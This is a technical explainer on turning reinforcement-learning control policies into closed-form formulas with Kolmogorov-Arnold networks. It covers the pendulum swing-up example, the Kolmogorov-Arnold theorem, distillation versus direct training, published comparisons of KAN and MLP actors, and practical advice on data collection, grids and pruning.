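# Extracting symbolic control policies from reinforcement-learning agents with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

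## Control policies, closed-form expressions and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to control an environment by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts itself to increase its rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The policy is usually a neural network with thousands or hundreds of thousands of parameters, and people can't tell from reading them what the controller will do. Symbolic policy extraction replaces the network with a closed-form expression, which is a finite formula built from constants, variables and a specified list of elementary functions and operations. One method uses a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), a network made of one-variable curves that a person can plot and sometimes replace with formulas. The other applies symbolic regression, an automated search over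 formulas, directly to the policy's decisions.

Most tests of KANs as a source of formulas are regression benchmarks, in which the network must recover a known function from data but does not control a system. Most of what researchers know about how formulas fail in control, including the pendulum results below, comes from formulas made without KANs.

### One pendulum, two forms of its policy

A rod hangs from a motorised pivot, and the controller has to swing it upright and keep it there. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, study the version in OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. Its equation of motion is

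$$\theta'' = \frac{3u}{l^2 m} + \frac{3g\sin\theta}{2l}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $u$ the motor's torque, $l$ and $m$ the rod's length and mass, and $g$ gravity. With $l = m = 1$ and $g = 10$ this becomes $\theta'' = 15\sin\theta + 3u$. The simulator clips the torque to the range from −2 to 2, so the motor contributes at most 6 while gravity contributes 15 on a horizontal rod. The motor can hold the rod still only within about 24 degrees of the vertical. From the bottom, it has to rock the rod back and forth to gather energy first, as *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains for a similar pendulum.

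Cyranka and colleagues trained a neural network on this task. It was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard design, which alternates weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. On paper an MLP with two hidden layers looks harmless:

$$a = W_3\,\sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 s + b_1) + b_2) + b_3$$

The trouble is in the matrices. For a network trained with DDPG, the algorithm on which Cyranka and colleagues' training method builds, *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning* counts 122,101 parameters. Cyranka and colleagues then fitted a formula to their network's decisions and tuned its constants:

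$$a = \frac{(-10.59\,\omega - 42.47\sin\theta)\cos\theta + 1.2\sin\theta}{5.06}$$

Here $\omega$ is the angular velocity. The formula's policy is close to the network's but not identical, because both the fit and the tuning changed it. Over 100 test episodes, the network scored −149 ± 86 and the formula −165 ± 113 (mean and standard deviation, higher is better).

A reader who knows a little mechanics can see some of how the policy works from the formula, but not from a table of weights. Near upright, $\cos\theta$ is about 1 and $\sin\theta$ about $\theta$, so the torque is roughly $-8.2\,\theta - 2.1\,\omega$, which is ordinary linear feedback that pushes against the lean and damps the motion. Near the bottom, $\cos\theta$ is about −1 and the velocity term changes sign, so the motor pushes along with the swing and adds energy to it. For a rod that hangs perfectly still, the formula gives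 a torque of exactly zero, so the rod stays there until something disturbs it.

### States, actions and returns

The state $s$ is the information on which the agent acts. For the pendulum it consists of three numbers, $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and $\omega$ (the sine and cosine spare the agent an artificial jump in the angle after a full turn). The action $a$ is the torque. The policy, usually written $\pi$, maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. After each action the simulator moves the pendulum on by 0.05 seconds and issues the reward

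$$r = -\theta^2 - 0.1\,\omega^2 - 0.001\,a^2$$

with $\theta$ taken as the shortest angle to upright. An episode lasts 200 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, and a recorded run of states, actions and rewards is a rollout. No pendulum can score above 0, and one that hangs motionless for a whole episode collects about −1,974. Against that scale, the gap between −149 and −165 is small.

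Cyranka and colleagues used TD3, an actor-critic method that trains two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy network, and the critic estimates future return, which is used to improve the actor. Once training ends, the controller can run without the critic. Extraction here refers to finding a formula for the actor. The 2019 study of symbolic regression worked on the critic's side and fitted a formula for a value function, which scores states but does not itself prescribe a torque.

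### Why extraction usually targets the mean action

TD3 produces a deterministic policy, with one action per state, while many other algorithms train a stochastic one. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a network with two hidden layers takes in the state of a cart with a pole on top and outputs the two parameters of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws its action. The random draws let the agent try actions it would otherwise never take.

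Exploration has little use after training. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which a network outputs a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, but its controller on a physical cart-pole applies only the mean. In all five experiments, this controller steadied the pole after gentle taps of up to about 14 degrees. The experiments covered only one machine and mild disturbances, but applying the mean is the usual practice, which makes $\mu(s)$ the natural target for a formula. Fitting to $\mu(s)$ also avoids the sampling noise that a formula fitted to sampled actions has to average out.

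A formula for the mean action omits $\sigma(s)$, so in a task that rewards unpredictability, such as a game against an opponent, it describes a different and probably worse controller. Some algorithms also squash the sampled action into the permitted range. The squashed mean then differs from the mean of the squashed actions, so it matters which one the formula reproduces. With a discrete set of actions there is no mean to fit, so the formula has to reproduce the scores or probabilities that the network assigns to each action.

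### The representation theorem and its rough curves

KANs take their name and their layout from a result that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1957, building on work by Vladimir Arnold. Any continuous function $f$ of $n$ variables, each between 0 and 1, has an exact representation of the form

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{2n+1} \Phi_j(z_j), \qquad z_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_{ij}(x_i)$$

in which every $\phi_{ij}$ and every $\Phi_j$ is a continuous function of a single variable. The inner functions $\phi$ bend the inputs one at a time, addition combines the results, and the outer functions $\Phi$ bend the sums. With the pendulum's three inputs, that makes 21 inner functions and 7 outer ones. Multiplication shows how addition can suffice: since $2xy = (x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2$, a product needs only squares and sums. The term $\omega\cos\theta$ in the pendulum formula splits up in just this way.

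The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem doesn't guarantee that a policy can be broken down into simple, readable curves, because it requires only that the function be continuous. Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, proves a simplified variant that shows why. Take the inputs 0.37 and 0.52. An inner function spaces out the digits of each number so that a weighted sum interleaves them, giving 0.3572. The sum preserves both inputs, so one outer function can separate the digits and return the value of the function $f$ at that point. This representation is exact, but it doesn't help a reader understand $f$, because the inner function is the same for every $f$ and everything specific to $f$ is in an outer function of the interleaved digits. The inner function also jumps, for instance between 0.3999 and 0.4. Kolmogorov's construction avoids the jumps by using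 $2n+1$ overlapping terms to cover the gaps, but its curves are still jagged at every scale.

On these grounds, Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, declared the theorem irrelevant to neural networks. Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, summarizes their two objections: the inner functions are highly non-smooth, and no fixed set of parameters can capture how the outer functions depend on the particular $f$. Later results weakened the first objection but did not remove it. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), the inner functions of an exact representation can be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their steepness has a fixed bound, but no smoother. *P1-KAN* (2024) likewise notes that they cannot be continuously differentiable. Sines, exponentials and polynomials are all smoother than an exact representation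 allows.

The obstacle applies only to a scheme that has to serve every continuous function. A particular function may well have a smooth decomposition, as the product does. Kurkova's reply in 1991 was to give up exactness, since ordinary smooth network units suffice for approximation to any chosen accuracy. The larger hidden layer in her construction needs about $m^2(m+1)^n$ units, where $m$ grows as the permitted error shrinks, so its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs $n$.

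Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, the paper that introduced these networks when it first appeared in April 2024, answered the objection with depth. The theorem's formula corresponds to two layers of one-variable functions. They allowed any number of layers of any width, in the hope that functions of practical interest have smooth decompositions once the network is deep enough. Their evidence is a single worked example, the function

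$$f = \exp\!\left(\tfrac12\left[\sin(\pi(x_1^2+x_2^2)) + \sin(\pi(x_3^2+x_4^2))\right]\right)$$

which nests squares inside sines inside an exponential. A three-layer KAN fitted it with smooth curves. A two-layer KAN with nine hidden nodes produced wildly oscillating curves on some connections, fitted worse, and began to overfit as the curves became more flexible. The example is persuasive about this function, whose formula has three levels to match the three layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of depth is hard to prove in general, and their theorem on approximation accuracy assumes from the outset that a smooth decomposition exists. Whether a trained control policy has one is an empirical matter, and this regression example cannot settle it.

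### A KAN layer, computed by hand

A KAN layer takes inputs $x_i$ and produces outputs

$$x_j = \sum_i \phi_{ij}(x_i)$$

Each connection from input $i$ to output $j$ carries its own learned function $\phi_{ij}$, the edge function, and the node at the end only adds. A deep KAN feeds the outputs of one layer into the next. In the usual design the edge function has two parts:

$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x) + w_s \sum_m c_m B_m(x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

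The SiLU is a fixed smooth curve, close to zero for very negative $x$ and close to $x$ for large positive $x$. It makes training easier. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, networks with this term learned the right shape sooner than networks without it. The second part is a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Training adjusts the coefficients $c_m$ and the two scales $w_b$ and $w_s$.

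The $B_m$ are B-splines, bumps that are non-zero only over a few neighbouring intervals of a grid. Basina, Vishal and colleagues (2024), in *KAT to KANs*, give the standard recursion. A bump of degree 0 equals 1 on one grid interval and 0 elsewhere, and each higher degree blends two neighbours of the degree below:

$$B_{i,p}(x) = r_{i,p}(x)\,B_{i,p-1}(x) + \bigl(1 - r_{i+1,p}(x)\bigr)\,B_{i+1,p-1}(x), \qquad r_{i,p}(x) = \frac{x-t_i}{t_{i+p}-t_i}$$

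where the $t_i$ are the grid points. The weight on the left-hand neighbour rises from 0 to 1 across that bump, and the weight on the right-hand one falls from 1 to 0. A grid of $G$ intervals with bumps of degree $k$ has $G+k$ of them. KANs mostly use $k=3$. Because each bump is local, a change to one coefficient alters the curve only in its neighbourhood. Locality has a drawback too, since the spline can follow the data only over the range that its grid covers. Implementations therefore shift the grid during training as the inputs to each edge change.

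For a calculation by hand, straight-line bumps ($k=1$) on two intervals will do. The grid points are −1, 0 and 1, and three triangular bumps peak there. At $x = 0.5$ the bumps centred on 0 and 1 both equal 0.5 and the bump at −1 equals 0. Let the two inputs be a scaled angle $x_1 = 0.5$ and a scaled angular velocity $x_2 = -0.5$. The first edge has $w_b = 1$ and coefficients (2, 0, −3), the second has $w_b = 0.5$ and coefficients (2, 0, −1), and $w_s = 1$ for both. (The numbers are made up for easy arithmetic.)

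| Edge | Input | SiLU part | Spline part | Edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from $x_1$ | 0.5 | 1 × 0.311 = 0.311 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5 | −1.189 |
| from $x_2$ | −0.5 | 0.5 × (−0.189) = −0.094 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 | 0.906 |

The node adds the two edge outputs, and the layer returns −0.283.

A single MLP unit with the same inputs would compute $\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and training sets only $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. The KAN layer instead applies a learned curve to each input before adding the results. This takes ten trainable numbers, five per edge, but a person can plot both curves and see how the angle and the velocity each contribute.

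A single KAN layer is clear, but it can only add separate effects. In the example, the angle contributes −1.189 whatever the velocity is, and no choice of coefficients can make that contribution depend on velocity. The pendulum formula contains the product $\omega\cos\theta$, which lets the velocity term damp the motion at the top and pump it at the bottom. To represent this product from these inputs, a KAN needs a second layer, whose curves act on sums such as $\omega + \cos\theta$ that have no physical meaning. Later versions add nodes that multiply. Liu and colleagues also concede that a KAN can be rewritten as an MLP and vice versa. The advantage for a reader therefore lies in how a KAN arranges its parts, and it is greatest when the network is small.

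### Symbolic regression and distillation

Ordinary regression fits the constants of an equation whose form is fixed. Symbolic regression also searches over the form. It proposes combinations of variables, constants and permitted operations, scores each candidate by its error and length, and keeps the best at each level of complexity. The choice of permitted operations affects the result. Cyranka and colleagues allowed only basic arithmetic on the three observations, $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and $\omega$, and searched with an evolutionary algorithm. When they added functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, the formulas grew more complex but the returns stayed about the same. KANs can be used in symbolic regression by replacing their edge functions one by one with short formulas, but they are not clearly better than other methods. Liu and colleagues report that KANs came second to last on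 one symbolic regression benchmark, and argue that their strength is that a person can inspect and steer the fit.

Distillation means fitting a student model to the outputs of a trained teacher. For a deterministic policy, one collects states $s_1,\dots,s_N$, records the teacher's action in each, and minimises the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\pi_{\text{student}}(s_i) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s_i)\right)^2$$

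The student may be a smaller MLP, a KAN or a formula, so symbolic regression on a policy's decisions is a form of distillation. Cyranka and colleagues drew their states from the replay buffer, the store of past experience that TD3 keeps during training. Besides the formulas, they distilled an MLP with only ten hidden neurons, which scored −157 ± 99 on the pendulum. This network is a useful comparison because it shows that a policy can shrink a great deal without becoming a formula. The error above is an average over the chosen states, so it doesn't directly measure the error on states outside the sample.

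### Three questions to keep apart

An MLP built from elementary functions is already a closed-form expression, even if it has 100,000 constants, so the question is whether a compact formula exists. A good fit by a KAN does not show that one does. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) trained a standard KAN with a multiplication node on $\sin(x)/x$. It fitted the function accurately, but none of its active edge functions closely matched a short formula from their list. They also point out that even if every edge has a short formula, the full expression can be cumbersome. This evidence comes from regression, but nothing about a control policy removes the problem.

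Whether the formula behaves like the original is a separate matter, and similar returns do not establish it. In the same comparison as their own formula, Cyranka and colleagues list one that Landajuela and colleagues had found in earlier work:

$$a = -7.08\sin\theta - \frac{13.39\sin\theta + 3.12\,\omega}{\cos\theta} + 0.27$$

It scored −150 ± 87, within 15 points of the −165 above. But when the rod is momentarily still at 85 degrees from upright, the formula of Cyranka and colleagues gives a torque of about −0.5, while the other divides by a cosine close to zero, so its output far exceeds the torque limit and is cut to −2. This difference can't be inferred from the two average returns alone.

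A short, faithful formula does not necessarily help anyone understand the controller. The clearest example of a readable policy here comes from a program search rather than from network extraction. In *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024), a language model wrote candidate programs for a pendulum swing-up, and the search selected one that first drives the motor hard in one direction or the other, then switches to linear feedback near the top. An engineer can follow that program and adjust the gains by hand. The extracted pendulum formula can be read in a similar way near the top and bottom of the swing, but only with some algebra and knowledge of mechanics, and that reading does not cover what the controller does in between.

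## Distilling a trained policy or training a Kolmogorov-Arnold policy from the start

Distillation fits a KAN to the decisions of a trained policy, usually an MLP, and then replaces the KAN's curves with formulas. In direct training, the KAN is the actor from the first episode, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm shapes its curves, which are converted to formulas after training. Most reinforcement-learning experiments with KANs measure returns and running times, and few extract a formula. The evidence below on how small a distilled student can be comes from ordinary networks.

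### What the formula is faithful to

With continuous actions, a KAN student minimises the same mean squared error as any other distilled policy. When the agent picks from a short list of actions, the teacher usually supplies a score for each, and the student has to match the preferences that the scores imply. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

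$$L = \sum_a p_T(a)\,\ln\frac{p_T(a)}{p_S(a)}, \qquad p_T = \mathrm{softmax}(q_T/\tau), \quad p_S = \mathrm{softmax}(q_S)$$

Here $q_T$ and $q_S$ are the teacher's and student's scores, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ matters because scores that estimate future return often differ very little between actions. With two actions scored 10.0 and 10.2, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.12 and 0.88. The lower temperature makes the teacher's preference much easier for the student to learn.

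*Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reports a student policy with 7% of its teacher's parameters that performed at least as well, though the student was an ordinary neural network, not a KAN.

Direct training uses no teacher. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), for example, trains an agent with a one-layer KAN as its actor and extracts the equations from that actor.

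"Faithful" therefore needs a named source. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), which deals with simulated creatures that teach each other symbolic policies, makes this explicit in its definition of distillation accuracy. The accuracy is the share of recorded inputs on which the symbolic policy $m$ and a source policy $\pi$ choose the same action:

$$\mathcal{A}(m,\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[m(p_i) = \pi(p_i)\right]$$

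$\pi$ can be the original MLP after distillation, but after direct training it is the KAN, because the KAN never copied another policy. Suppose a company replaces its MLP controller with a directly trained KAN and extracts a formula that matches the new controller exactly. The formula is not evidence of how the old controller behaved, even if both earned the same return. For example, the pendulum is left-right symmetric, so a policy that first swings it left and one that first swings it right can earn identical returns from the same hanging position while applying opposite torques.

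Distillation has a weakness of its own, which is that the formula ends up two steps away from its source. Write $\pi$ for the MLP, $k$ for the KAN student and $f$ for the formula. Their root-mean-square errors over the same set of states obey

$$\mathrm{RMS}(f-\pi) \le \mathrm{RMS}(f-k) + \mathrm{RMS}(k-\pi)$$

If the KAN's torque differs from the MLP's by 0.10 and converting the KAN to a formula shifts the torque by another 0.15, the formula may differ from the MLP by as much as 0.25. The formula therefore has to be compared with the MLP itself, because it can match the KAN closely and still differ from the MLP.

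### How PPO trains an actor

Most of the KAN actors discussed here learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. PPO alternates between running the current policy and improving it on the steps just recorded. For each recorded action it estimates the advantage $\hat A$, which is how much better things went than the critic expected. Actions with a positive advantage should become more probable and the others less. The size of the change is the ratio

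$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

and PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2 and the clip function cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits. If a good action had a probability of 0.50 under the old policy, the algorithm gains nothing from pushing it past 0.60 in that round. The caution is sensible because the advantage estimates come from the old policy's experience and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it.

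Training a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) policy from the start with reinforcement learning is harder than regression on a fixed dataset, because each improved policy visits different states and the critic's training targets depend partly on its own predictions. KANs' results on regression benchmarks may therefore not carry over.

### How well KAN actors learn

In *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2026) tested this on the five classic-control tasks in Gymnasium: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart (CartPole), a two-link arm that has to swing up (Acrobot), and two versions of an underpowered car in a valley. In each run, the actor and critic were either both KANs or both MLPs, with matched parameter counts. They tried several sizes of each design, trained for up to 6,000 episodes with ten paired random seeds, and switched off exploration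 when evaluating the policies.

The KANs reached similar performance with about 40% fewer samples. Averaged over the tasks, their advantage in return peaked at about 41.6% after 2,250 episodes and narrowed to about 7.5% by the final checkpoint. The KANs mainly learned faster, and both designs often ended up with similar returns. The pattern held when random noise corrupted the training rewards. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, because the effect varied strongly between tasks. An average of relative gains is also hard to interpret when CartPole's returns are positive and the pendulum's are negative.

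A KAN that learns quickly may also be too large to read. The largest KANs in the comparison had two hidden layers of 16 nodes. On CartPole, with four inputs and two actions, such an actor contains 352 curves. The averages don't show whether a KAN small enough to read would learn as quickly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a much larger actor, with more than 40,000 curves in three layers, to control a simulated lettuce greenhouse. That is too many to turn into a compact formula edge by edge. Profit was 3.892 ± 0.147 euros per square metre with KANs and 3.755 ± 0.165 without them, a difference within the spread.

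Kich, Bottega and colleagues (2024) described their work in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Online Reinforcement Learning* as the first use of KANs in a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained PPO agents on six simulated robots for a million steps each, with five seeds. Their KAN actor had no hidden layer and averaged 348 parameters, compared with 5,348 for the standard MLP. When both actors were trained with an MLP critic, the KAN scored 2,644 and the MLP 1,803 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the KAN scored only 889 and the MLP 3,439. The paper reports overall means of 1,540 for the KAN and 1,482 for the MLP, but the six returns it lists average about 1,071 and 1,316, which puts the MLP ahead.

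An actor without a hidden layer is a single KAN layer, so it can only add up the separate effects of the observations. This restriction seems to do little harm on HalfCheetah. *KANELÉ* (2025) trained a similar one-layer actor on that task, and it scored 2,339, against 1,676 for an MLP with about five times as many parameters. When the actors used 8-bit numbers, the scores were 2,762 and 1,559. Neither study included a plain linear controller, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the learned curves and how much from the policy's simplicity.

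Shallow actors have done worse in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *KAN v.s. MLP for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and a one-legged hopper, scaling scores so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. With an MLP critic, a KAN actor without a hidden layer averaged 7.4. One hidden layer of 64 nodes raised this to 67.1, and two raised it to 73.6, close to the best MLP agent's 78.2. The gain required well over a thousand curves.

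KANs may work worse as critics than as actors. Guo and colleagues' best agent with KANs in both roles averaged only 58.4, although its critic also had fewer layers than the MLP critics. In an early open-source trial on CartPole, a KAN trained with Q-learning learned unstably and struggled to solve the task across many seeds. In Q-learning, the network learns a value for each action and there is no separate actor. KANs did learn the same task with PPO in Riehl and colleagues' experiments, so the problem may be the trial's settings or value learning rather than CartPole itself.

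*KAN-Dreamer* (Shi and Luan, 2025) provides the clearest contrary evidence. It uses DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains the actor on episodes generated by that model. The task was to control a simulated walker from camera images alone, and every version had about 10.5 million parameters in total. With an MLP actor and critic, the agent reached a return of 900 after about 250,000 steps. With KANs in both roles it needed nearly 900,000, and with FastKAN, a variant that uses Gaussian bumps in place of splines, about 520,000. The final scores were close, at 977 with MLPs, 957 with KANs and 964 with FastKAN.

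In other modules, KANs slowed learning when they processed the images, but FastKAN matched the MLP when it predicted rewards and whether an episode would continue. Shi and Luan attribute the contrast to the critic's moving targets, and their KAN critics did settle at a higher error. Because they replaced actor and critic together, the experiment doesn't isolate the actor's share of the delay. It also covers only one task, which is poorly suited to extraction because the actor's inputs are internal variables of the learned model, and a formula in them would have no obvious physical meaning.

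### What a KAN costs to run

| Source | What was timed | KAN | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kich and colleagues | 1,000 steps of HalfCheetah | 3.39 s | 0.37 s |
| Guo and colleagues | one training epoch, two hidden layers in actor and critic | 87.0 s | 20.4 s |
| Shi and Luan | training to a return of 900 | over 8 h (FastKAN 2.5 h) | 1.1 h |
| *KANELÉ* | one decision on a configurable chip | 4.5 ns | 893 ns (estimate) |

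The KANs were several times slower on ordinary processors, and the CartPole trial also found a slowdown of more than tenfold. Splines take more arithmetic than a fixed nonlinear function, and standard software is highly optimized for the matrix products of an MLP. Part of the slowdown comes from the implementation. *Concurrent training methods for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2025) reports that its own KAN training method took 2.3 seconds on a regression task using a single processor thread, compared with 17.5 seconds for MATLAB's neural networks on a graphics processor. But in the same paper, FastKAN had difficulty matching the training times of ordinary networks.

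The order reverses on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits an engineer can configure for one network, where each curve can be stored as a lookup table. The MLP in the *KANELÉ* comparison was too large for the chip, so its time is an estimate. It also had more parameters than the KAN and used different design software, so the factor of about 200 applies only to these two designs.

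Hoang, Gupta and Harris (2026), in *Ultrafast On-Chip Online Learning via Spline Locality in Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, argue that KANs' reputation for slowness reflects assumptions about graphics processors. An input to a spline of degree $S$ on $G$ intervals activates only $S+1$ of its $G+S$ coefficients, so a chip can skip the rest at each update. Their Acrobot controller uses two of the six coefficients on every edge. It learned one step at a time on a changing version of the task. With 144 parameters, it reached a return of −104, while MLPs with 147 and 1,412 parameters stayed at −500, the score for never reaching the goal. This is good evidence for KANs in controllers that must keep learning on a small chip, but weak evidence about ordinary training, where MLPs do learn.

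For extraction, much of this cost is temporary. If the formula replaces the network in service, the KAN's speed matters only while it trains.

### Which route fits which case

Distillation is the appropriate route when a controller is already in service and people want to know what it does. Retraining would produce another controller, whose formula would not explain the original. Guo and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning with an MLP and then explaining the result with a KAN. Distillation also gives the KAN a regression problem with fixed targets, the setting in which KANs have most of their supporting evidence. The same recorded decisions can be used to train students of many sizes, whereas direct training needs a new reinforcement-learning run for each size of actor.

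Direct training makes more sense when no policy exists yet, or when its owner is free to replace it and a simulator makes retraining easy. It removes one of the two approximation steps. Riehl and colleagues' results suggest that it may also require less experience on small tasks with physically meaningful inputs. On a task like Shi and Luan's walker, it could increase training time from an hour to a working day. An MLP critic is a reasonable default for direct training because the critic is not part of the extracted formula.

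The choice also depends on which policy will be deployed. Riehl and colleagues propose training with a KAN while samples are scarce, then distilling it into an MLP that takes less compute to run. A formula taken from the KAN would then describe the deployed MLP only as closely as the MLP copies the KAN, so the two-step problem returns in the opposite direction. If the KAN is deployed, the formula only has to match the KAN. If the formula is deployed, how well it controls the system matters more than how closely it matches any network. None of these studies runs both routes on the same task, so none directly measures which route yields the shorter or more faithful formula.

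## Collecting the policy's decisions and fitting a small network to them

Distillation into a KAN starts from a table of states and the action the teacher chose in each. A KAN trained directly as an actor needs a similar table, because pruning relies on averages over recorded states. The fitting advice below comes mostly from regression tests, while the evidence on data collection comes from imitation learning and from studies that extracted rules or formulas without KANs.

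### Recording what the teacher does

The first step is to run the trained policy from varied starting states, with exploration switched off, and store each state with its action. For the pendulum, 100 episodes of 200 steps give 20,000 rows. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) extract symbolic controllers for mobile-phone networks and also store the raw outputs from which the trained policy, or teacher, samples its actions. Their students then apply the mean for continuous actions or the highest-scoring option for discrete ones.

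Lu and colleagues fit a separate student to each action dimension, because a joint search over formulas for all of them grows too large. A KAN can have several outputs, but one small KAN per output is easier to prune and read. On a live test network, their formulas for dividing up radio capacity kept 78% of the teacher's reward, and their logical rules for switching phones between cells kept 87%. Both systems also included a layer that condensed the measurements and a filter that corrected unsafe actions, so these figures don't measure the distillation alone.

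Removing the noise from a policy's actions changes the policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, rewrites trained policies as logic programs and treats the version that always takes the most probable action as a separate teacher. This noise-free version can have a higher or lower return than the noisy one. It makes sense to measure its return before fitting anything, since a loss caused by removing the noise could otherwise be mistaken for a fitting error.

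Collecting the policy's decisions in a small, finite environment doesn't require rollouts. Garrido-Merchán lists all 16,944 reachable states of a puzzle with two rooms, a key and a door, and queries the teacher in each. The states of a continuous system can't all be listed. A fine grid over the pendulum's angle and velocity approximates a full list, but fitting to a uniform grid gives states the controller almost never reaches the same weight as states it reaches constantly.

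A KAN's spline grids initially cover inputs from −1 to 1, which suits $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. If the recorded $\omega$ runs from −8 to 8, dividing it by 8 brings it into the same range. The division has to be undone in the final formula, so a coefficient of −16.8 on $\omega/8$ becomes −2.1 on $\omega$. Grids that follow the data can also handle unscaled inputs. Liu and colleagues first tried normalisation to keep the range of every curve's input fixed, but this worked less well than moving the grids.

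The test set should consist of whole episodes, say 20 of the 100. Neighbouring rows are only 0.05 seconds apart and almost identical, so a random split of the rows would fill the test set with near-copies of the training data, and the measured error would understate the student's error on new episodes.

### Grid, width and depth

Researchers write a KAN's shape as a list of layer sizes. A [3,5,1] KAN for the pendulum has three inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which makes 15 + 5 = 20 curves. With cubic splines on five grid intervals, each curve has eight spline coefficients and two scales, so the network has 200 parameters.

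The usual way to choose the grid is to start coarse and refine it. Liu and colleagues refit each trained curve on a finer grid by least squares and then continue training. In their test, a KAN that began with 20 intervals got stuck at a poor solution, while one refined from 3 to 5, 10 and 20 intervals did not. Too fine a grid can overfit, however. They fitted the function $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ to 1,000 samples with a [2,5,1] KAN, which has about 15 parameters per grid interval and so has as many parameters as samples at 67 intervals. The test error was lowest at around 50 intervals and rose after that. Rows from rollouts overlap heavily, so 20,000 of them carry less information than 20,000 independent samples, and overfitting may begin at a coarser grid than the number of rows suggests.

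A grid that is too coarse also makes the network harder to read. Liu and colleagues found that a KAN with such a grid tends to combine several inflexible curves to imitate one flexible curve. For extraction, five to ten intervals seem a reasonable start, because the curves we want to find, such as a sine or a square, don't need a fine grid.

Width is easier to choose because pruning can remove extra nodes. Liu and colleagues started with five hidden nodes for the same function, and pruning removed all but the one it needed. A network with one hidden node also predicted new data better than one with five. Depth needs more care because a network with too few layers can develop the wildly oscillating curves described earlier. When Liu and colleagues used more layers than the function needed, the surplus edges became nearly straight lines if the fixed part of each edge function was linear. With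 the usual SiLU, the extra layers could leave a complicated structure even under a penalty for unneeded edges. Two layers are therefore a sensible first attempt for a policy with a few inputs, and a third is worth adding only if the held-out error stays high.

### Penalising and pruning edges

Ordinary training has no reason to leave an edge unused. The penalty of Liu and colleagues first measures the size of each edge function as its average magnitude over the $N$ recorded inputs:

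$$|\phi|_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\phi(x^{(n)})\right|$$

The total $|\Phi|_1$ for a layer is the sum over its edges, and $p_{ij} = |\phi_{ij}|_1/|\Phi|_1$ is each edge's share. Training then minimises

$$\text{mean squared error} + \lambda\sum_{\text{layers}}\Bigl(|\Phi|_1 - \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}\Bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The second term in the brackets is the entropy, which is high when many edges share the work equally. Four edges of size 0.25 have the same total as one edge of size 1 and three of size 0, but the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in the first case and 0 in the second. The entropy term therefore favours concentration, and without it Liu and colleagues found many duplicate curves. On the same test function, all five hidden nodes stayed active with $\lambda = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.001$ two remained, nearly identical apart from their sign, and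 with $\lambda = 0.1$ only one did.

Pruning then removes every hidden node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing edge function has a size of 0.01 or less. This threshold is absolute, so expressing a torque as a fraction of its limit, rather than as a value between −2 and 2, can affect which nodes are removed. Dividing the actions by their limit before fitting makes the threshold comparable across tasks.

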